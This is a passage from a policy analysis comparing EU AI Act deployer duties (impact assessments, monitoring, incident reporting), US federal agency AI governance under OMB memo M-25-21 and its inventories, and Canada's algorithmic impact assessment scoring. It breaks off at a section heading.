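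A FRIA covers the first use of a system. In similar cases the council may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment made by the supplier. It must update the information if it "considers" that an element has changed or gone out of date. The EU sets no interval for updates, whereas Colorado would have required a new version every year. The EU duty to update therefore doesn't arise if the council never checks for changes.

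The council must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, of the results, but it does not need the regulator's approval before it starts using the system. Public authorities must also register their use of the system in an EU database, with a summary of the findings. Banks and insurers do not have to. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other agencies that protect fundamental rights can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the deployer if necessary. This allows agencies with a reason to question the FRIA to read it.

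### Data protection assessments and the draft template

Many deployers already have to write a data protection impact assessment under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation. Hiring software that scores people will usually require one, so a private employer that doesn't have to carry out an FRIA probably still has to write this assessment. Article 26 of the AI Act requires the employer to use the supplier's information when writing it.

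The original AI Act stated that a FRIA "shall complement" the data protection assessment. The amended Article 27(4) lets the deployer refer to relevant sections of the data protection assessment, or copy them in, where these already meet an obligation. This should spare the council from describing the same recruitment process twice. However, a regulator may need to read both documents to follow the council's reasoning, and a data protection assessment that concentrates on the security of applicants' files may contain little about age discrimination.

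A form that combines the two assessments can still be long. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a network of data protection officers in Catalonia, is 64 pages long. It begins with a description of the project, followed by a check of whether the organisation needs either assessment.

The official form is still a draft. The Commission published it with an explanatory notice on November 16, 2026, and will accept comments until January 15, 2027. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The notice gives guidance on which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do so and how their duty relates to the supplier's. This guidance addresses the question ENNHRI had raised.

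The template's questions follow the order of the six elements, so human oversight comes under the fifth and complaints under the sixth. The Commission repeats the Act's wording that deployers must revise the information if they consider that an element has changed. The form could usefully include a question about how a council would notice such a change, although Article 27 does not require an answer.

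Once the template is final, deployers will have to use it and submit it to the regulator. The Commission also plans an online version. First, the AI Office wants to test the draft in practice, and it gave deployers until December 4, 2026 to volunteer. Participants will apply the template to one of their own systems. If too many volunteer, the AI Office will choose a mix of deployers by country, sector and size. The trial should produce completed assessments, which Colorado never had.

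ENNHRI had also recommended a public consultation, so that a broad range of views could shape the questionnaire early on. The Commission is now holding one, but on a complete draft. Article 27 does not require a deployer to consult anyone when it writes its own FRIA. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) includes participation in the method it recommends to EU-funded researchers, but this advice has no official force.

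### What every deployer must do

Article 26 requires both the private employer and the council to use the system according to the supplier's instructions and to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

A single clause of the Act requires deployers to monitor the system's operation "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, inform the supplier. It sets no schedule or metrics for this monitoring. Organisations that use AI to identify people from stored biometric data, such as recorded video, have a more specific duty to report on that use to regulators every year.

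The duty to respond is much stricter. If a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the supplier or distributor and the regulator without undue delay, and it must suspend use. It does not need proof. In Colorado, a deployer that had discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to report it.

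Deployers must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Other laws, particularly on data protection, may set a different period. Six months is short for hiring. An employer may need a year to find out whether the people it hired did the job well, and by then it may have deleted the rankings it would want to check.

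Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. For the uses in Annex III, deployers must also inform anyone the system makes or helps make decisions about, including job applicants, who are not yet workers. Deployers need only tell these people that they are subject to the system. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements, but only if they ask for it.

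Banks must carry out a FRIA for credit scoring, but they fulfil the AI Act's monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. Their financial supervisor normally enforces the AI Act as well.

The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 26, which contains the duty to monitor. This fine does not cover Article 27, which requires the FRIA, so each member state sets its own penalty for a missing assessment. Member states also decide how far to fine public bodies.

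### One fault, from the log to the regulator

Suppose the council starts using the hiring software in January 2028. On March 6 the supplier installs an update that misreads long employment histories by dropping everything before the most recent 25 years. Applicants over 50 lose points as a result. The system logs every score, but no alarm goes off because the software is running as the update specified.

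On May 4 the head of recruitment finds that older applicants reach interview at 0.58 times the rate of younger ones. A colleague checks the logs and sees that older applicants' scores fell on March 6. The council now has reason to believe that the software endangers a fundamental right. It informs the supplier and the regulator, switches off the ranking and has recruiters read the applications.

The council must also decide whether this is a "serious incident". The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights. EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, so the fault probably qualifies. If it does, the council must immediately inform the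 supplier, then any importer or distributor and the regulator.

The supplier receives this information through its post-market monitoring system, which Article 72 requires it to run and to base on a written plan. The system collects and analyses data, including data from deployers, on how the product performs throughout its life, so that the supplier can identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Here the supplier might check its other customers and find the same drop at two more councils.

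Under Article 73 the supplier must report a serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened. It must do so immediately after establishing a causal link between system and incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets outer limits, which run from the day when the supplier "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident:

| Kind of serious incident | Latest report | If the count starts on May 4 |
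|---|---|---|
| Most incidents, including the council's | 15 days | May 19 |
| A person's death | 10 days | May 14 |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | May 6 |

After a death, the supplier must report as soon as it suspects a causal link between its system and the death. A "widespread infringement" is, roughly, one that harms people's collective interests across several member states, so if the faulty update had reached employers throughout Europe, the supplier might have two days to report instead of 15. The words "where applicable, the deployer" leave some doubt about when the deadline starts to run. If the council waited ten days before telling the supplier, the supplier could argue that its 15 days began only then, but a regulator could disagree.

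A supplier that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and complete it later. It must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could obscure the cause. If the council cannot reach the supplier, the reporting rules apply to the council. The regulator must take appropriate measures within seven days of the notification and inform the bodies that protect fundamental rights. National authorities must notify the Commission of any serious incident.

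Some sectors report less under the AI Act because they already report under other laws. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, and a death is reported under the medical device rules.

The European Commission expects incident reports to help regulators identify harmful patterns early, according to its *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*. The same drop in scores at three councils would be such a pattern, and no single council could see it. The Act required guidance on reporting by August 2, 2025. The Commission issued a draft, with a reporting form, on September 26 of that year, according to its consultation notice *AI Act* (2025).

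The chain depends on the comparison that the head of recruitment made on May 4. If she had made it only once a year, in January, the council could lawfully have deleted the March logs, which showed that the scores fell on the day of the update. No step requires the council or the supplier to notify the applicants who were ranked lower because of the fault. They would have to learn of it from the press or from a regulator that chose to inform them.

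### When the duties start

The EU postponed the high-risk rules largely because the technical standards for meeting them were late. Two European standards bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By then they had published only the standard on quality management and were still developing the others. Several member states had also been slow to set up their regulators.

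Under the new dates, Articles 26 and 27 apply to systems in Annex III from December 2, 2027. They apply to high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028, but such AI needs no FRIA unless it also appears in Annex III.

It is less clear when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. The consolidated wording in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives August 2, 2026 as the Act's general starting date, followed by a list of exceptions. The two articles are in a chapter that the postponement does not mention, so formally they already apply. But they concern only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk. Until December 2, 2027, suppliers therefore cannot have a duty to report on any system in Annex III. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, accordingly gives December 2, 2027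 and August 2, 2028 as the starting dates for incident reports. That reading is sensible, although the legislation does not state it explicitly.

For older systems the duties may start much later, or never. Under Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the starting date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amendment's recitals, the relevant date is when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A supplier that first sold its hiring software in 2026 could therefore sell the same design to new customers in 2029 without meeting the new requirements.

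"Operators" include deployers, so a bank using an unchanged scoring model from 2026 would apparently be exempt from both the FRIA and Article 26's monitoring duty. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the systems haven't changed. Most commercial software changes too often to stay exempt for long, but the rule gives suppliers a reason to describe each redesign as minor.

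### Monitoring on the supplier's terms

Deployers monitor on the basis of the supplier's instructions, so the supplier largely decides what monitoring involves. Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures and maintenance, and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. It does not require the supplier to specify which outcomes the deployer should compare, how often, or what result should make the deployer stop using the system.

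A supplier could instruct a council to check weekly that the system is processing applications. A council that did so would be monitoring on the basis of the instructions, but it would have missed the fault of March 6. Its FRIA would not make up for this, because the fifth element describes human oversight according to the same instructions.

The supplier has reasons both for and against writing demanding instructions. Such instructions make its product more expensive to use than a competitor's. But the supplier needs information from deployers for its post-market monitoring, and thorough instructions help it argue that a customer who ignored them was at fault.

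The amendment removed one possible improvement, a binding template for the supplier's monitoring plan. The original Act required the Commission to adopt this template by February 2, 2026, with a list of the elements that every plan must include. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. The plan remains compulsory, as part of the system's technical documentation. The recitals justify the change as giving suppliers the flexibility to adapt their monitoring to their own organisation.

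That is reasonable for firms as different as makers of hiring software and exam-marking software. But a binding list could have required every supplier to state what it expects deployers to measure and send back. The guidance will also appear only three months before the duties begin, when many suppliers will already have written their plans.

The duty to suspend use applies even to a deployer that has faithfully followed poor instructions, so the council could not defend continued use by pointing to the weekly check. But the duty applies only once the council has reason to suspect a problem, and the weekly check would not give it one. The amendment also requires the Commission to write guidelines on Article 26, though it sets no deadline. Those guidelines could explain what adequate monitoring involves. The amended Act lets deployers process sensitive personal data to detect bias, under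 strict conditions, but does not require them to look for it.

For now, a deployer has the most influence over the instructions before it signs the contract. The council could require, as a condition of purchase, that the instructions list the figures to compare each month and the values at which to call the supplier.

### Whether human oversight corrects biased advice

Articles 26 and 27 both rely on people to catch the software's mistakes. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this assumption in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). In the experiment, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a generic system that discriminated, and others used one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

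The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the advice was biased. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, although the participants' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, participants prioritized their company's interests over fairness, and the researchers concluded that reviewers need guidance on when to override the system.

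The result is less surprising given that a recruiter who reads one application at a time can catch an absurd ranking but cannot tell whether the software ranks most people of the applicant's age too low. A rejected applicant cannot tell either. In the council's example, recruiters had worked with the rankings for two months before a comparison of age groups exposed the fault.

The best defence of the Act is that it requires more than having someone look at the output. Article 26 requires that overseers have training, authority and support, and Article 14 requires suppliers to design their systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The experiment measured what professionals do with advice, and the interviews suggest that they lacked clear rules for rejecting it. Trained reviewers with such rules might do better. Decisions in an experiment also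 lack the consequences of real ones. People might be more careful when the consequences are real, or less careful when they are short of time.

This reply depends on evidence that training changes what reviewers do, which the experiment does not provide. The amendment has also relaxed a related duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. They must now take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The stricter wording in Article 26 still protects people affected by high-risk systems, but it does not define competence or set a test for it.

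A deployer could test its own reviewers. Each year, the council might mix 20 altered applications in with the real ones, each with a ranking it knows to be wrong, and count how many the recruiters correct. If they caught 4 of the 20, the council would know it could not rely on their review to protect applicants. It could state that figure under the fifth element of its FRIA, where a description of who does the reviewing would otherwise satisfy Article 27.

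## United States federal agencies: the April 2026 deadline

The EU's duties for deployers of high-risk systems begin in December 2027, but a comparable deadline for US federal agencies has already passed. On April 3, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, gave agencies 365 days to apply minimum practices to their most consequential AI. They had to stop using any system that did not comply. Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can see part of how agencies responded.

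The rules are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It replaced a Biden administration memorandum but kept many of its practices. It does not cover national security systems, and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices. It creates no rights for the public, so people harmed by a system cannot base a claim on it alone.

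### Which uses are high-impact

The minimum practices apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
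- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including sensitive or classified information

Vought also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact if the output is a principal basis for their actions. The categories include face matching by law enforcement, medical diagnosis, risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry, and screening of applicants for federal jobs. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a use does not meet the definition. The chief AI officer can overturn the official's conclusion at any time, and the agency must publish a summary of the conclusion with its justification.

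Whether a use is high-impact therefore depends heavily on the words "a principal basis". The choice of "a" over "the" suggests that an output can be one of several main grounds for a decision. Under the memorandum, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. On that reading, a ranking that federal recruiters consult before choosing whom to interview would usually count.

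### What the assessment must contain

An agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact use, and update it periodically. The assessment has seven parts:

1. the intended purpose and expected benefit, supported by metrics or qualitative analysis and compared with the agency's existing process
2. the quality of the data and their fitness for the purpose, including what they contain about legally protected groups
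3. the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, with planned measures against the harms
4. a schedule for periodic reassessment, and the requirements for reassessment after a significant modification
5. the costs and any expected savings
6. the results of an independent review
7. the signature of the person who accepts the risk

Comparing the software with the existing process is useful because biased software may still be an improvement on the staff it assists. Neither Colorado's repealed Act nor the EU's Article 27 requires this comparison.

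Under the fourth part, the agency sets its own timetable for reassessment, which could be lenient. But the definition of "significant modification" is strict and covers changes in the context, scope or purpose of use, as well as changes to the software, if they make earlier evaluations or documents misleading. A new use that had this effect would therefore require a reassessment even if the supplier had not changed the code.

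The independent reviewer works for the same agency but must not have taken part in developing the system. The reviewer identifies concerns and gaps, and the agency must put those comments in the file and show them to whoever signs. That person can sign despite the objections. But the signature supplies a named owner, one of the five marks of an operational description, and makes it harder to claim later that nobody knew of the risk.

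### The practices outside the document

Monitoring is a separate duty, as in the EU, and isn't one of the seven parts. Vought describes it more fully than Article 26 does. Agencies must test their systems and have people review them periodically, looking for harm to performance or security and for possible violations of privacy and civil rights law. The monitoring must be designed to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its data or context of use. That would cover a faulty update and the kinds of drift that affect hiring software. The memorandum doesn't specify a metric, an interval or a threshold.

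Before deploying a system, an agency must test it under conditions that reflect real use. If the supplier will not share its code or data, the agency can send the system queries and examine the answers. Staff who operate the system need regular training specific to it. The agency must also provide human oversight and a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. People affected by a decision must be able to get a timely human review and to appeal, and staff and the public must have a way to give feedback.

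Most of these duties are qualified. Agencies must monitor "where feasible", provide a fail-safe "when practicable", and offer appeals and feedback "when appropriate" or "where appropriate". None of the practices requires an agency to tell people that it used AI in a decision about them, so some will not know to appeal.

### From practice to public field

Since 2020, federal agencies have had to list their AI uses every year. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* page directs them to post a machine-readable file of every use they can release. The government-wide inventory appeared on April 14, 2026. It contained 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, about half of them deployed or in pilots, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The total a year earlier was 1,757.

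For high-impact uses, agencies report their progress on each minimum practice in a separate field of the inventory, so an outsider can check a system practice by practice without asking for the assessment. The entry for Mobile Fortify, a phone app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), attracted particular attention. Agents use the app to photograph a person's face, fingerprints or identity documents. Government systems compare the images with existing records and return possible matches with biographical details.

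ICE had been using the app since May 20, 2025. These were its answers the following January, as recorded in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*:

| Practice | ICE's answer for Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | In progress |
| Impact assessment | In progress |
| Potential impacts | To be identified during the assessment |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Monitoring | Protocols in development |
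| Operator training | The same words as for monitoring, apparently by mistake |
| Fail-safe | In progress |
| Appeals | Process in development |
| Feedback from users | In progress |

MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that DHS was still setting up periodic training for the app's operators. So after eight months of field use, ICE had not finished any of these practices.

Whether this broke the rules at the time is debatable. The memorandum requires an assessment before deployment, and ICE launched the app almost seven weeks after Vought signed it. But agencies had until April 2026 to document that they had implemented the practices, and ICE could argue that none of the practices were due before then. Either way, testing that was still "in progress" in January could not have informed the decision to launch in May.

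The entry also shows a split between provider and deployer within a single department. ICE wrote that it did not own, train, test or evaluate the matching models. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), another part of DHS, runs them with technology from NEC. CBP is therefore better placed to measure the models' accuracy, but ICE's agents are the ones who discover when the app has misidentified someone. Unless ICE counts those errors and reports them to CBP, neither agency will know how often the app is wrong in the field.

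Even a complete inventory entry would leave out much of how a match is later used. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes that results feed into wider vetting and can affect travel privileges and admission to the country, but that the inventory does not document these connections.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that DHS's inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that DHS and ICE failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because an agency can fill in a required field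 with "in progress" without having done the work.

### What agencies reported in April

When the deadline passed, the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the results ranged from agencies that reported full compliance to agencies that did not reply.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most work to do and appears to have finished it. It filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. It retired four other uses or returned them to a pre-deployment stage, where the practices do not yet apply. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. Its new inventory listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information from documents.

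Elsewhere the inventories did not always support what spokespeople said. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the monitoring protocols were unfinished and that nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department said it had decommissioned nothing, but its inventory listed a high-impact pilot as retired and gave no information about an appeal process for the two remaining high-impact uses. Because each practice had its own field in the inventories, within days reporters could spot discrepancies that a general statement of compliance would have hidden.

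Two agencies reduced their obligations by removing the high-impact label from some AI uses. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system. The EPA's one remaining deployed high-impact use did not yet meet all the requirements. These changes may well have been right, since an office assistant that drafts emails is seldom a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

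The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services (HHS) neither replied nor posted updates. Homeland Security had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, rejected this as an excuse because agencies had known about the deadline for a year.

### What Homeland Security published in July

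DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, the department had generally filled in the risk management fields for its more than 50 high-impact uses. The Justice Department, where 36 per cent of listed uses are high-impact, has apparently still not published an update.

A filled-in field shows that an agency reports having done something, but not how often a face-matching app identifies the wrong person. Unlike Canada, OMB does not require agencies to publish the assessments themselves. The July update also cannot show what safeguards were in place in April, when DHS was supposed to have stopped using any high-impact system that lacked them. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, said the months in between should raise "pretty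 big questions".

The update listed several retired systems. ICE ended its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated noncitizens from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. It also retired a tool that scored job applicants' résumés, months after introducing it in January. The Coast Guard retired a system for spotting people in distress in the water.

Other changes left the public with less information. CBP moved an identity tool for travellers out of the high-impact category without giving a reason, and erased the safeguard fields it had previously completed. ICE reclassified its licence plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had become operational in September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields, all of which had read "in progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices only if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief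 AI officer has certified them. Even then, the agency must apply the practices where practicable. The plate reader is an odd candidate for this exemption because agents have already used it operationally for months.

By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration raised one system, a screening tool called "Answer Engine," to high-impact. It described the tool's safeguards but marked the appeal process as not applicable. ICE also disclosed that a translation tool it used in immigration interviews had been operating since June 2025, although the previous inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

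Mobile Fortify's setting may also be changing. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, reports that ICE plans to give potentially more than a thousand agencies an app that checks a person's immigration status by scanning their face. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, describes a DHS document with plans to give local police the technology that federal immigration agents use. If this is Mobile Fortify or a version of it, giving it to local police would almost certainly be a significant modification. Local officers meet different people for different reasons than immigration agents do, so an assessment written for immigration agents would not describe those encounters. ICE would have to reassess the app, but the memorandum does not bind the police departments that receive the app.

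### Reclassification as a way out

The retirements are the best evidence that the deadline had an effect. Veterans Affairs withdrew four systems, and Labor and NASA said they had stopped uses that did not comply. The Hurricane Score had lasted seven years before it disappeared in the first update after the deadline. But DHS did not say why it retired these tools. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the score had not worked as intended. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* notes an earlier NBC News report that an error in an AI résumé tool had sent untrained recruits to ICE offices, though it is unclear whether this was the tool DHS retired. The deadline may have prompted these decisions, or only given DHS a convenient time to announce them.

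Much of the other evidence of reclassification predates the deadline. In January, DHS listed 51 active uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but "determined not". For most of the 46, it said that the AI only supported a decision. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool that helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. DHS wrote that the tool's outputs were limited to standardised address data. Those addresses may well determine whose homes officers visit, even though they don't determine whether someone is deportable.

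The practice has occurred under more than one administration. According to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*, DHS initially placed 33 per cent of its 2024 uses in the Biden administration's equivalent categories, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended with about 20 per cent.

HHS classified only two of its nearly 450 AI uses as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*, compared with 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. The year before, HHS had put four uses in the stricter categories, and none of them remained there. One of the four sorted reports about the safety of children released from the government's care and recommended which reports to handle first. A very similar entry in the new inventory mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete. The public entry doesn't show whether HHS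 removed the recommendations or only shortened the description. The lower classification is defensible if HHS removed them, but otherwise the children face the same risk as before with fewer safeguards.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, extended this reasoning to federal hiring. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, even though job screening is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. In OPM's view, if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official supplies the justification for the decision. OPM wanted to reassure agencies that had assumed every use of AI in hiring fell under the strict rules. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected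 that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates will plainly affect who gets the job.

He has the stronger case. OPM's argument works only if the human review is independent, and in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice. Under OPM's reading, a federal agency could exempt its hiring software from monitoring by citing human review, even though it would need monitoring to find out whether that review works.

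Agencies have rarely used waivers. To waive a practice, a chief AI officer must determine in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify it again every year, and publish a summary. FedScoop found that the Energy Department was one of the few agencies with a waiver in use. It exempted a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, although the department did not classify the tool as high-impact. Waivers are probably rare because they require more paperwork than reclassifying a system, which exempts it from all the practices at once, usually with an explanation of a sentence or two and no annual certification.

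DHS has since given itself a broader power to make exceptions. A directive that took effect in September lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of CDT, who objects that such waivers need no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no public notice and no expiry date. The waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to the minimum practices. DHS's own additional limits, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, are easier to waive.

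The deadline seems to have worked best where an agency had accepted that its systems were high-impact. Veterans Affairs did so for most of its inventory and then had to complete the required work on each system or withdraw it. Where an agency disputed the label, the deadline had little effect. New York's hiring law has the same weakness, since employers decide whether it covers them.

OMB could make agencies' classifications easier to check by requiring any agency that downgrades a system to keep the earlier safeguard fields public. This rule would have prevented CBP from erasing its own. OMB could also ask for evidence that a system's output is not a principal basis for decisions, such as the share of planted errors that officials catch.

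## Canada: a scored questionnaire that sets the safeguards

Canadian federal departments answer a questionnaire about an AI system, and the score places it at one of four impact levels. The level determines how much notice, explanation, human involvement and outside review the system needs. US agencies instead decide whether a system is high-impact by interpreting a definition, and the EU's assessment has no score. Canadian departments must also publish the completed questionnaire, whereas US agencies publish only inventory entries.

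The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The secretariat works for the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. The government launched the directive in March 2019 and applied it to new systems from April 2020. It covers technology that makes an administrative decision about a person or helps an official make one. The secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives appointments to the public service as an example of such a decision. A federal department that ranked job applicants with the hiring software would therefore have to complete an assessment, even if its recruiters read every application, but a private employer would not.

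### What the 2025 revision changed

The current version dates from June 24, 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the revision increased transparency, made senior officials more accountable, and strengthened testing and monitoring. The questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, also grew from 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation in an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page to 65 and 41 in the May 2026 version.

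Under the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), departments now have to state whether the system performs differently for people of different ages, races or disabilities, and whether any difference is justified. They must also state whether they have checked for proxies, meaning data such as a postcode that can stand in for a protected characteristic.

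The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) had proposed further requirements. Departments would log complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these findings to correct problems. Before launch, they would send the secretariat a summary of how their use of the system was fair and effective. The government's published summary of the final revision is too general to show how much of the proposal was adopted.

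The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, notes that the secretariat has changed the scoring and that its staff call the assessment a work in progress. A score from 2022 is therefore not directly comparable with one from 2026.

### How the scoring works

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page sets out the calculation, which has four steps:

1. The department answers the 65 risk questions. The points add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
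2. It answers the 41 mitigation questions, which are worth at most 77 points. Consultation accounts for 10 of these, and measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy for the other 67.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80 per cent of the maximum, which in practice means 62 points, the department deducts 15 per cent from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands.
4. It converts the result into a percentage of 169. Up to 25 per cent is level I, 26 to 50 is level II, 51 to 75 is level III, and anything higher is level IV.

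Suppose a federal department scores the hiring software at 56 per cent, or about 95 points, which is level III. The software stays at that level if it has 61 mitigation points. One more "yes" can bring the total to 62, and the department then deducts 15 per cent of the score, or 8.4 percentage points, which lowers it to 47.6 per cent, or level II.

The deduction lowers the level only for systems a little above a boundary, with raw scores of roughly 26 to 29, 51 to 58, or 76 to 88 per cent. A system at 90 per cent stays at level IV however many safeguards it has.

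Questions about data are worth up to 55 points and questions about impact up to 52, so a system that combines personal information from many sources can score higher than one whose mistakes do more damage. The secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about a purchased system can end up with a lower risk score than one that has investigated it.

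### What each level requires

The table shows the main requirements in the directive's April 2023 text. The secretariat's 2026 guidance confirms that the requirements for peer review and human involvement still become stricter at higher levels, but a department should check the exact wording against the current version.

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
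| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever the department offers the service | Also published documentation about the system | As level III |
| Explanation | General explanation of common results, published | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As level II | As level II |
| Human involvement | None required | None required | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | As level III |
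| Peer review | None | One expert, or an article in a peer-reviewed journal | As level II | Two experts, or an article |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's deputy head | The Treasury Board |

The requirements increase most from level II to level III, where a person must make the final decision and a senior official must approve the system. Staff must also complete training courses, whereas at level II the department only has to provide documentation.

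### When safeguards reduce the safeguards

In the example, the department's score crosses that threshold in the other direction, falling from 56 to 47.6 per cent. A recruiter would have had to make every final decision at the higher score, but the directive would now let the software reject applicants by itself, and the deputy head would not have to approve its use.

This is questionable because the mitigation points need not come from safeguards that do the same job as a human decision. A department earns points for keeping an audit trail, building in privacy from the start and removing names from data. These measures are useful, but none of them corrects the software when it ranks an applicant wrongly. A department could skip consultation and still pass the threshold, since it needs only 62 points and the other measures are worth 67. It could probably also report having no monitoring and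 still pass, because those 67 points are spread over 37 questions and few can be worth much individually.

The secretariat has partly addressed the problem by stating that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change that level, and that only a new assessment can. A department therefore can't introduce the human decision that level III requires and then declare itself at level II. But this rule applies after the scoring and does not justify letting the mitigation answers reduce the requirements. A new assessment can also give credit for measures introduced since the last one.

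There is a reasonable case for the deduction. It is modest, at 15 per cent, and gives departments a reason to build safeguards early. Departments also complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. Many questions change from "Will you" to "Do you have", so by launch a department should be claiming credit for safeguards that exist, and it must be ready to produce evidence on request. Still, the department scores itself, and a low score means less work for it. The government could keep the incentive and remove most of the danger by basing the requirements for human decisions and approval on the raw score alone.

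### Monitoring, updating and publishing

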